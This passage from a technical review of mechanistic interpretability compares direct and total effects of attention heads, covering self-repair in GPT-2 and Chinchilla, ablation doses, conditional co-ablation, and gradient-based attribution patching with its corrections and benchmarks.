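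Steering every head was slightly more successful than steering only the heads chosen by the direct ranking, so the ranking was not needed to make the model follow the system instruction. The ranking mainly helped by reducing repetitive outputs, which were rare either way but about 14 times as common when every head was steered.

Zeng and colleagues also tried random heads, heads their criterion rejected, and heads selected with a gradient-based method. They report that direct logit attribution matched or beat all these alternatives on this task and produced the fewest repetitive outputs.

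The steering method may favour direct effects. It changes the value vectors after the model has processed the prompt, so it affects only what heads read while the model is writing its answer. It cannot alter how earlier tokens in the prompt have already influenced one another, and many indirect heads act at that stage. The intervention is also strong and covers many heads at once, so a few wrongly chosen heads may make little difference.

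### Changing the reference direction

The choice of direction can change how related measures rank heads, just as the choice of comparison tokens affects direct logit attribution. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a score that projects each head's output onto a direction built from the model's own responses.

The score comes from DiffHeads, a method intended to reduce social bias by disabling attention heads. The model answers questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" A response counts as unfair if it chooses a group and fair if it declines to. If c is the vector that a head writes at one token of a response and v is the reference direction, the head's score is

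score = average over response tokens of max(0, c · v)²

Unlike direct logit attribution, this score ignores negative contributions. A head with c · v equal to 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half has an average direct contribution of zero, but its score here is 4.5. Alam standardised the scores within each layer because residual stream vectors grow with depth, which would otherwise inflate the scores of entire layers.

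The description of DiffHeads leaves open whether v should come from the final layer or from the same layer as the head. Alam tried both on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, Alam took the top 20 heads for unfair responses and dropped those also in the top 20 for fair ones, which left 10 heads. The two versions shared only 2 of the 10. Two random sets of 10 from Qwen's 784 heads would share about 0.13 heads on average, so the overlap was greater than chance, but most of the selected heads differed.

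Alam then disabled each set and tested the models on 80 new questions. The table shows the share of classifiable answers that were unfair.

| Model | Reference direction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Qwen | Same layer as the head | 76.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama | Same layer as the head | 70.8% | 79.5% |

With one reference, the selected heads in Qwen appear to have almost no effect. With the other, eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way, which is statistically significant and the opposite of the intended effect. Alam excluded the apparent improvement in Llama because 31% of the model's responses became impossible to classify. The remaining increase in Llama was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

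To check that the procedure could detect an effect, Alam reversed the selection and disabled heads that scored highly for fair responses but not for unfair ones. With the original choice of reference for each model, this changed 8 of Qwen's answers and 13 of Llama's from fair to unfair, and none the other way. These heads seem to help the models decline such questions.

It remains unclear whether the score measures bias. The score correlated strongly with response length, but when Alam varied the instructions, length explained only 1% of the variation among short answers. Prompt wording explained 64% of the variation overall. Among short answers, the fairness label also matched almost exactly whether the answer named a social group. A head could therefore score highly only because it helps produce group names.

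### When the measures are likely to agree

None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so any account of when direct and total effects agree is tentative. Token position is the clearest factor, because the two measures must disagree about any head that matters but acts before the final token. Agreement is most plausible for heads like the correct letter heads, which act at the final token and copy the answer. But the Gemma heads show that, even at the final token, being close to the output does not guarantee that the two measures agree.

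The gap between direct and total effect also depends on the task, even within a single model. On the second set of problems, removing the supporting Gemma heads together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.80 for integrals but only 0.16 for determinants. Their direct effects were close to zero on both tasks, so they understated the total effect slightly for determinants and badly for integrals. Agreement between the two measures on one task is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on another.

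The number of heads selected affects how much a disagreement between the two measures matters. With ten heads, a few differences in rank can replace much of the list, as in the comparison of retrieval heads by Gema and colleagues. Larger lists are more likely to share heads across the two measures, but they also include more heads that contribute little. Steering every head makes the choice of measure irrelevant, and Zeng and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they left some heads out.

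Which heads to select also depends on the purpose. Heads can be useful for steering even if the unsteered model does not rely on them, but an explanation has to include the heads that the model uses. An explanation of the Chinchilla circuit that omitted L24 H18 would not show what determines where the correct letter heads attend, even if one could control the answer well through those heads alone.

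Conversely, a well-located component can be hard to steer. Agarwal and colleagues found that Phi's preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the model in 97% of determinant errors and all integral errors. They subtracted the direction that separates minus from plus at two of the late MLP layers responsible. On the second set of integrals, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 3 of 68 in Phi.

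## What later components do when a head is removed

When a researcher removes a head, later components receive a different input and may write more towards the right answer. The head's total effect is then smaller than its direct effect, as with head B in the earlier example. Because of this self-repair, the heads that write the answer in real models can have a low total effect.

### The backup name movers

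Wang and colleagues found the effect while checking whether they had missed any name movers in GPT-2 small. They removed all three known name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Repeating the search with the ordinary name movers removed revealed eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these resemble ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Another mostly copies the first "John", and the last copies the second "John", apparently because it tracks the subjects of clauses.

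In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the three name movers' outputs to zero, which lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads, which already contributed a little, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

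Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. However, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda offer the more speculative explanation that several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one leaving a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads also copied names. Some backup heads also copy names in ordinary text with nothing removed. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements, so the explanation can cover only some kinds of head.

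### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues measured the strict direct effect and the total effect of every layer in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For the total effect, they replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer destroys what it writes and may also disrupt later layers. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. To find out why, they ran a layer-by-layer test:

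1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer.
2. Replace the output of one layer and rerun the model.
3. Record all the direct effects again and compare them with the first run.

Replacing a layer cannot change earlier layers, and it reduces the replaced layer's direct effect to about zero, so any other difference is a later layer's response. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, replacing one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP layers that lowered the logit of the intact model's most likely token also responded, lowering it less after the replacement.

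The two responses can produce the same direct and total effects. Suppose a layer adds 2 to a logit, and a later component always subtracts whatever the layer adds. The net contribution is 0 with or without the layer. Now suppose the later component writes nothing in the intact model but adds 2 when the layer is removed. The net contribution is 2 either way. The layer has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0 in both cases, but it supplies part of the final answer only in the second.

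McGrath and colleagues then repeated the test for every layer and prompt, adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later components. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 would have a total effect of about 0.6. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the lost contribution was restored.

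Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where almost all of it came from reduced erasure, as MLPs suppressed the token less. Other attention layers took over little. Very early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, and the last layers had only a direct effect.

### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in individual heads and in ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured two changes, both for the logit of the correct next token:

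self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, a head might have a direct effect of 0.5, which falls to about zero after the replacement. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The formula subtracts a direct effect from a total effect, so it gives the indirect effect under another name. In the earlier example, the result is 1.2 for head B and −1.8 for head A, which supplies information to B. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result for a helpful head "downstream breakage" and leave it aside. For A, the negative result is the mediated influence that a search for indirect heads is meant to find.

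Researchers measured every head in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, removing the head lowered the logit by less than its direct effect. The researchers found the same pattern in other model families on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens, later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the result of removing the head. An average over prompts can therefore suggest a steady rate of repair when hardly any prompt shows that rate.

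Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often succeed despite this repair. A few heads usually matter much more than the rest, so one of these can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. The problem is greater for borderline heads, and on narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. (Attention and MLPs in the same layer of this model run in parallel.) The only thing left that can respond is the scaling factor ρ in the final normalisation. If removing a head changes this factor to ρ′ and nothing else responds, then

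change in logit = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) × original logit + (ρ/ρ′) × change in direct effect

The first term can be large even when the scaling factor barely changes. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ρ/ρ′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

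The same calculation for a logit difference of 3.56 gives a first term of only 0.07. Normalisation can therefore account for much more self-repair when a study measures single logits than when it measures logit differences, even with the same heads and prompts.

A head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream and shrinks the factor. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The ratio ρ/ρ′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with outputs from other texts, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zero. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's direct effect was positive.

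Across models, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later components and normalisation together repaired 60% of the direct effect, for example, normalisation's 30% would be half of the repair. They limited the ratio to between 0 and 100% on each token to avoid extreme values, and advise treating it as a rough indication.

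Much of the remaining repair came from neurons in late MLPs. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the self-repair is 0.7x. When the researchers removed a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired the most usually followed this pattern.

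A few neurons often had large effects. For a late head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the final MLP made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons. The repairing neurons differed between prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. The researchers estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly and largely cancel one another, so picking the strongest neurons after the fact exaggerates their share.

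### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that researchers have misread these results. In their account, later components always respond in proportion to an earlier component's signal, rather than switching on when something is missing, and an ablation only changes how much signal they receive. Standard ablations change the signal by an amount the researcher does not control, so the measured compensation depends partly on how far the replacement shifts the activation.

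The test used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement cut the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57%.

Let a be such a neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

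λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps the two. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −5 | +5 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to remove the signal, here reverses it on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the statements are balanced, but not for every pair. Pairs whose two activations are close together get extreme doses, which reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the data. Inserting a value from a random prompt of the same task gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, about half the time, and a dose near −1 otherwise.

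To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dose and then replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement under the same kind of dose. The resulting fall in the preference for the right verdict is the component's contribution at that dose. They fitted a straight line for each component:

contribution = baseline + γλ

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the signal weakens, so it counteracts the change, while one with a positive γ passes the signal on.

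The lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on.

One Gemma neuron, for example, contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 at a dose of −1. A straight line between these values gives −0.5 at a dose of 0, so with the signal removed, the neuron would still oppose the right verdict, but less strongly. It would support the verdict only after the signal had partly reversed.

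Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit releases a response that already exists in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this, since a head with a negative slope can still contribute positively before any head is removed, as the backup heads do as a group.

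The new account changes the explanation of self-repair more than it changes the earlier measurements. The total effect of removing a component can still be much smaller than its direct effect, whether later components switch on or respond in proportion. The reduced erasure that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found is a proportional response. Differences in how much an ablation changes a component's output could explain some of the variation in self-repair between tokens, and they are a good reason not to compare amounts of self-repair across studies that used different ablations.

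Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. These results do not conflict, because swapping an activation for its partner's does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not apply to deletion.

Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for proportional responses also comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from components selected because they write recognisable words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The responses flattened beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings some components may be inactive until an ablation triggers them.

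Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found a related dependence on distance in attention heads. The difference between a head's noising and denoising scores is the interaction between that head and the rest of the model. For six heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, this interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the head's output.

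The two scores also ranked heads less similarly when the corrupted prompt differed more from the original. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when the corrupted sentence contained unrelated names.

### Removing the main heads and ablating again

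A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head, however carefully a researcher measures each head there. Gong and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

score = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The effect is the size of the change in the model's whole output distribution, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. Subtracting the second term keeps heads that were already important from being selected in place of the backups. With the three name movers as the main heads, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates. Testing them takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, or 284 runs per prompt.

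The table shows how well different rankings recover the eight backup name movers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Ranking heads by | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
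| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect | 0.971 |

The last method does best, but it requires knowing the two names and closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally chose the backups.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any damage of similar size would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the score to 0.40. Normalisation does not explain the result either, since holding the scaling factors at their original values raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

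A freezing test showed that the backup heads compensate for the removed name movers. The researchers removed the name movers but held the eight backup heads at their original outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, whose results varied widely. The backups' direct contributions had risen by 1.11, about twice the loss from freezing them, so other components may compensate when the backups cannot.

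The results were weaker beyond the name movers. Gong and colleagues ran twelve further tests on four groups of heads, comparing the scores with the loss from freezing each head. The rankings agreed more often than not in eleven tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to already know which main heads to remove. Removing the recovered backups too and repeating the search could reveal further levels of redundancy, but each round would move the model further from its normal activations.

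### Telling compensation from mediation

If a helpful head's total effect is larger than its direct effect, this suggests that later components mediate some of its effect. If the total effect is smaller, this suggests that they compensate for its removal. The two effects are comparable only if they are calculated with the same replacement value and output measure. Otherwise the gap may come from the baselines, as it might for the Phi-4 head that had a large direct effect but almost no total effect.

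The layer-by-layer test of McGrath and colleagues can then show which later components respond. It works equally well for single heads and neurons:

| Arrangement | Total effect compared with direct | Later components' contribution after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Larger | Falls |
| Backup | Smaller | Rises, from near zero or above |
| Erasure | Smaller | Becomes less negative |
| Normalisation | Smaller | All contributions grow by the same factor |

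A change in a later component does not prove that it accounts for the gap between the head's direct and total effects, because changes in other components may cancel its effect. To test this, the researcher removes the head again while freezing the component at its output from before the removal. If the damage grows, the component was compensating for the missing head, and if it shrinks, the component was carrying the head's influence to the output.

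In the earlier example, removing B lowers the logit difference by 1.8, or by 3 with C frozen, so C compensates for B. Removing A lowers it by 2.0, but by only 0.2 with B frozen, so B mediates A's effect. Removing A with only C frozen lowers it by 3.2. A's total effect therefore combines mediation through B with compensation by C. The gap of 1.8 between 2.0 and 0.2 is only the net result, and it would be zero if the mediation and compensation were equal in size.

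Path patching is the natural next step for a head that acts through other heads, and it can also show which of their inputs the head affects. If a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect, a second round of ablation is more useful because it can reveal heads that become important when the first head is removed.

The sign of the interaction measured by Vaidyanathan and colleagues gives a hint about where to look and takes less computation, since it requires only patching in both directions. It was negative for the name mover 9.9, which other heads can replace, and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6, whose effect depends on other heads also functioning. The sign does not identify the other heads involved.

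These tests are evidence against choosing heads by total effect alone. Doing so would discard name movers, which write the answer in the intact model, because the model has replacements for them. Total effect is the right measure for predicting the result of disabling a single head. An explanation of how the intact model produces its answer should also include heads with large direct effects, unless freezing shows that later components erase what those heads write.

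## Estimating every head's effect with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the total effect of every head from three passes through the model. It multiplies the sensitivity of the logit difference to small changes in each head's output by the change that replacing that output would make. The estimate can be badly wrong when the model responds non-linearly. It can also measure direct effects instead of total effects if the code blocks some of the routes from a head to the model's output.

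### Three passes for all heads

Let z be a head's output on the original prompt and z′ its output on the replacement prompt. Let Y(z) be the logit difference when the head outputs z and everything after it recomputes. The total effect is Y(z′) − Y(z). If Y changed at a constant rate between z and z′, we could find the total effect from that rate alone:

Y(z′) − Y(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂z

Each entry of the gradient ∂Y/∂z is the rate at which Y changes with the corresponding entry of z. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule backwards through the model from Y, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every head. The two forward passes supply z and z′, and estimating each head's effect then takes only a dot product.

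In the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the gradient of the logit difference with respect to A's output is the sum of 0.2 from A's direct route, 3 from the route through B, and −1.2 from the route through B and then C, which is 2.0. Changing A's output from 1 to 0 therefore has an estimated effect of (0 − 1) × 2.0 = −2.0. This is exactly the total effect because every response is linear.

For 500 pairs of prompts, attribution patching needs 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes, while exact patching of GPT-2 small needs 72,000 patched runs. Attribution patching would need the same number of passes for Chinchilla, a larger model. The saving is even greater for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component.

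Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then running exact patching from the top of the ranking down. If a head's estimate is too high, the researcher wastes one run, but if it is too low, the researcher may never test the head. They therefore focused on important components that the method ranks too low, and found two common causes of this error.

### Saturated attention

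A head's attention is saturated when nearly all of it falls on one token. Small changes in the matching scores then barely affect the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even if the replacement would redirect the attention completely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of attention a name mover places on "Mary" adds 5 to the logit difference, and that its attention to other tokens has no effect. If s is the matching score of "Mary" relative to the other tokens, the attention weight on "Mary" is

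w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The softmax reduces to this function, the sigmoid, when only one score varies. Its slope is w(1 − w). On the original prompt, s is 6, which gives a weight of 0.9975 and a slope of 0.0025. Replacing the head's query lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.1192. The logit difference falls by 5 × (0.9975 − 0.1192) = 4.39, but the gradient predicts a fall of 5 × 0.0025 × 8 = 0.10.

| Score before | Score after | Exact change | Gradient estimate |
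|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −4.39 | −0.10 |
| −2 | 6 | +4.39 | +4.20 |
| 0 | 8 | +2.50 | +10.00 |

The second row shows the same replacement in reverse, and the estimate is nearly right because the starting point is on a steeper part of the curve. The estimate in the third row is too high, which an exact test would reveal.

To correct for saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

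estimate = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · gradient with respect to those weights

In the example's first row, this gives (0.1192 − 0.9975) × 5 = −4.39, the exact answer. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. Keeping the computation that low requires a shortcut for keys, because a new key at one token can affect the attention of every later token. The shortcut works because changing one key leaves the ratios among the other attention weights unchanged. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a new key raises the first to 0.8, the other two become 0.15 and 0.05.

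Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B, an open model, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a replacement prompt about Beijing. Uncorrected estimates ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often where the replacement greatly changed the attention weights. The correction removed many of these errors.

However, the correction covers only replacements of a head's own queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries, so the gradient for their outputs still passes through the flat part of the name movers' softmax, and their estimates can remain close to zero. A corrected score can show that a name mover's query matters, but finding the heads that supply that query requires path patching or a version of the correction for individual connections, which Kramár and colleagues also discuss.

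### Cancellation between routes

A head's estimated total effect is the sum of its estimated direct and indirect effects. When these have opposite signs, a small error in one can remove most of the total.

Suppose that replacing a head lowers the logit difference by 3.0 directly and raises it by 2.7 through later components, for a total effect of −0.3. The direct part is easy to estimate because it is linear apart from the final normalisation. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is −3.0 + 2.97 = −0.03, a tenth of the true value. Understating the indirect part by 10% would exaggerate the total effect. For a head that acts only indirectly, a 10% error would change the estimated total by only 10%.

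Heads with backups are prone to this error because self-repair gives them indirect effects that oppose their direct effects. The gradient can therefore make these heads look even less important than exact patching does.

The correction for cancellation, GradDrop, computes the estimates once for each layer of the model, each time treating that layer's output as a constant in the backward pass. This removes every route through the layer. GradDrop then averages the sizes of the estimates, ignoring their signs. In a five-layer model where the head above is in layer 2 and acts indirectly only through layer 4, the estimates are:

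| Layer held constant | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | −0.03 |
| 2, the head's own layer | 0 |
| 4 | −3.00 |

The score is (3 × 0.03 + 0 + 3.00) / 4 = 0.77. The divisor is 4 instead of 5 because the head's own layer always contributes zero. The score overstates the true effect of 0.3, but it is still high enough for the head to reach the exact test. In a 36-layer model with the same two routes, the score would be only 0.11, because only one layer separates them. GradDrop makes such a head easier to find but doesn't guarantee that it will rank highly.

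On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. It helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because two routes whose effects nearly cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues suggest using both GradDrop and the softmax correction for a single pair of prompts, and only the softmax correction for attention heads over many pairs.

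Effects can also cancel across prompts. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

Across Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative tested, including patching components in groups. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts. Group patching can also check what the ranking missed. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. A large difference would indicate a missed component, while small differences put an upper limit on the size of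 any effect the ranking is likely to have missed.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients reduces the error from saturation by taking the gradient at several points between the original and replacement values:

estimate = (z′ − z) · average gradient between z and z′

In the saturation example, s moves from 6 to −2. The sigmoid's slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 0.111, so the estimate is 5 × 0.111 × (−8) = −4.45, close to the exact −4.39. With enough points, the method is exact for a single head.

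Following a separate path for every head would take even more computation than patching each one exactly, so researchers often move many components at once, for example by interpolating between the embeddings of the two prompts. The gradients are then computed with other components also moved from their original values, so the method may no longer converge to the effect of replacing one head alone.

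### Replacing gradients with relevance coefficients

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats attention weights, the scale factor in normalisation, and part of each MLP activation function as constants in the backward pass.

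For example, many MLP neurons use the GELU function, which multiplies the input x by Φ(x), a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At x = −0.75, the gradient is almost zero because the curve is near its lowest point. If a patch changes x to 2, the neuron's output rises by 2.12, but the gradient predicts a rise of about 0.002. RelP holds Φ(x) at its original value of 0.227 and predicts 0.227 × 2.75 = 0.62. This is still too low, but the neuron no longer appears irrelevant.

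Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary-and-John task, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs, and they suggest that better rules for attention might help.

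RelP's current rule misses the same effects as tracing with frozen attention patterns. In the saturation example, it changes the estimate from −0.10 to exactly zero. RelP's high correlations for MLPs are therefore not evidence that it can find indirect heads such as the S-inhibition heads.

RelP requires no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, but they were made up of learned features and individual neurons, not attention heads.

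### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on the same tasks and models. It began with four tasks and five models across two tracks. Each method scores every component or connection, and the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes, built from the highest-scoring ones, reproduce the full model's behaviour. In the original comparison, the best methods used gradient attribution or learned a mask specifying which components to keep.

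Later entries have improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable estimated contributions both worked particularly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP in place of integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 and reported that it works well for scoring connections between larger components. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported that a method trained to score connections ranked first on the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set.

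A method can rank high on this leaderboard without accurately predicting each head's total effect. The benchmark scores components as a group, so a method can do well by including a backup head whose individual effect is close to zero. Comparisons with exact patching, such as those in the RelP study, test only whether the estimates are right for individual components.

### What the backward pass leaves out

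A gradient estimates the total effect only if the backward pass follows every route from the head to the output. Detaching a value in neural network training software leaves the forward pass unchanged but makes the backward pass treat the value as a constant, so the gradient omits any effect that passes through it.

The version of the earlier example with an MLP shows the consequences. The MLP reads A's output and adds 0.5a to the logit difference.

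| Values detached | Estimated effect of A | Equivalent measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | Total effect |
| C | 3.7 | Effect with C frozen |
| B and C | 0.7 | MLP-inclusive direct effect |
| B, C and the MLP | 0.2 | Strict direct effect |

In a full transformer, detaching all later heads, MLPs and the final scale factor ρ leaves a gradient of (u_Mary − u_John) / ρ. Multiplying this by the change in the head's output gives direct logit attribution. The same formula can therefore give any of the main measures, so readers can't tell from the name "attribution patching" alone which one a study calculated.

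In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) measured how this can affect a ranking. The study examined how Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 attention heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes each code one character at a time, and the first letter selects a broad clinical area. Saha Roy estimated how much replacing each head's output with its average would change the model's preference for the character it wrote over the alternatives.

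The original code detached the head outputs in every attention layer, which cut all paths through later queries, keys and values. Saha Roy describes what remained as each head's direct path. Because the code detached outputs in the attention layers, the later MLPs should have stayed in the calculation, so this would be the MLP-inclusive direct effect.

To test the estimates, Saha Roy measured the exact effects of all 1,600 heads by patching them at ten decisions about the first letter, all from one patient's note. The table compares each method with these exact effects. The last column gives the effect of each method's top 20 heads as a share of the effect of the exact top 20.

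| Method | Correlation with exact effects | Top-20 effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, later attention detached | 0.36 | 48% |
| Gradient, all paths intact | 0.84 | 92% |
| Integrated gradients, later attention detached | 0.22 | 29% |
| Integrated gradients, all paths intact | 0.63 | not reported |
| Direct logit attribution | −0.11 to +0.07 | not reported |

Restoring the missing paths nearly doubled the recovered effect, and 16 of the resulting top 20 heads were also in the exact top 20. Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient, perhaps because the implementation moved every layer at once, which Saha Roy suspects gave the model unnatural inputs. All ten decisions came from the same note, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for other notes or tasks.

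The error became apparent when Saha Roy applied the method to the 64 tokens leading up to a point in the model's reasoning. The estimates were zero at every token except the last, because with later attention detached, no gradient could reach heads at earlier tokens. Checking for zeros at earlier tokens is therefore a simple test of whether a backward pass includes indirect effects.

Saha Roy then reran the analysis with all paths intact on 50 notes. For the later characters of each code, the old and new top-40 lists shared 30 heads. L27H11 and L27H13, two middle-layer heads that act through later layers, ranked higher in the new list. But the rankings from two halves of the original notes differed by about as much, so the choice of notes could explain much of the difference between the lists.

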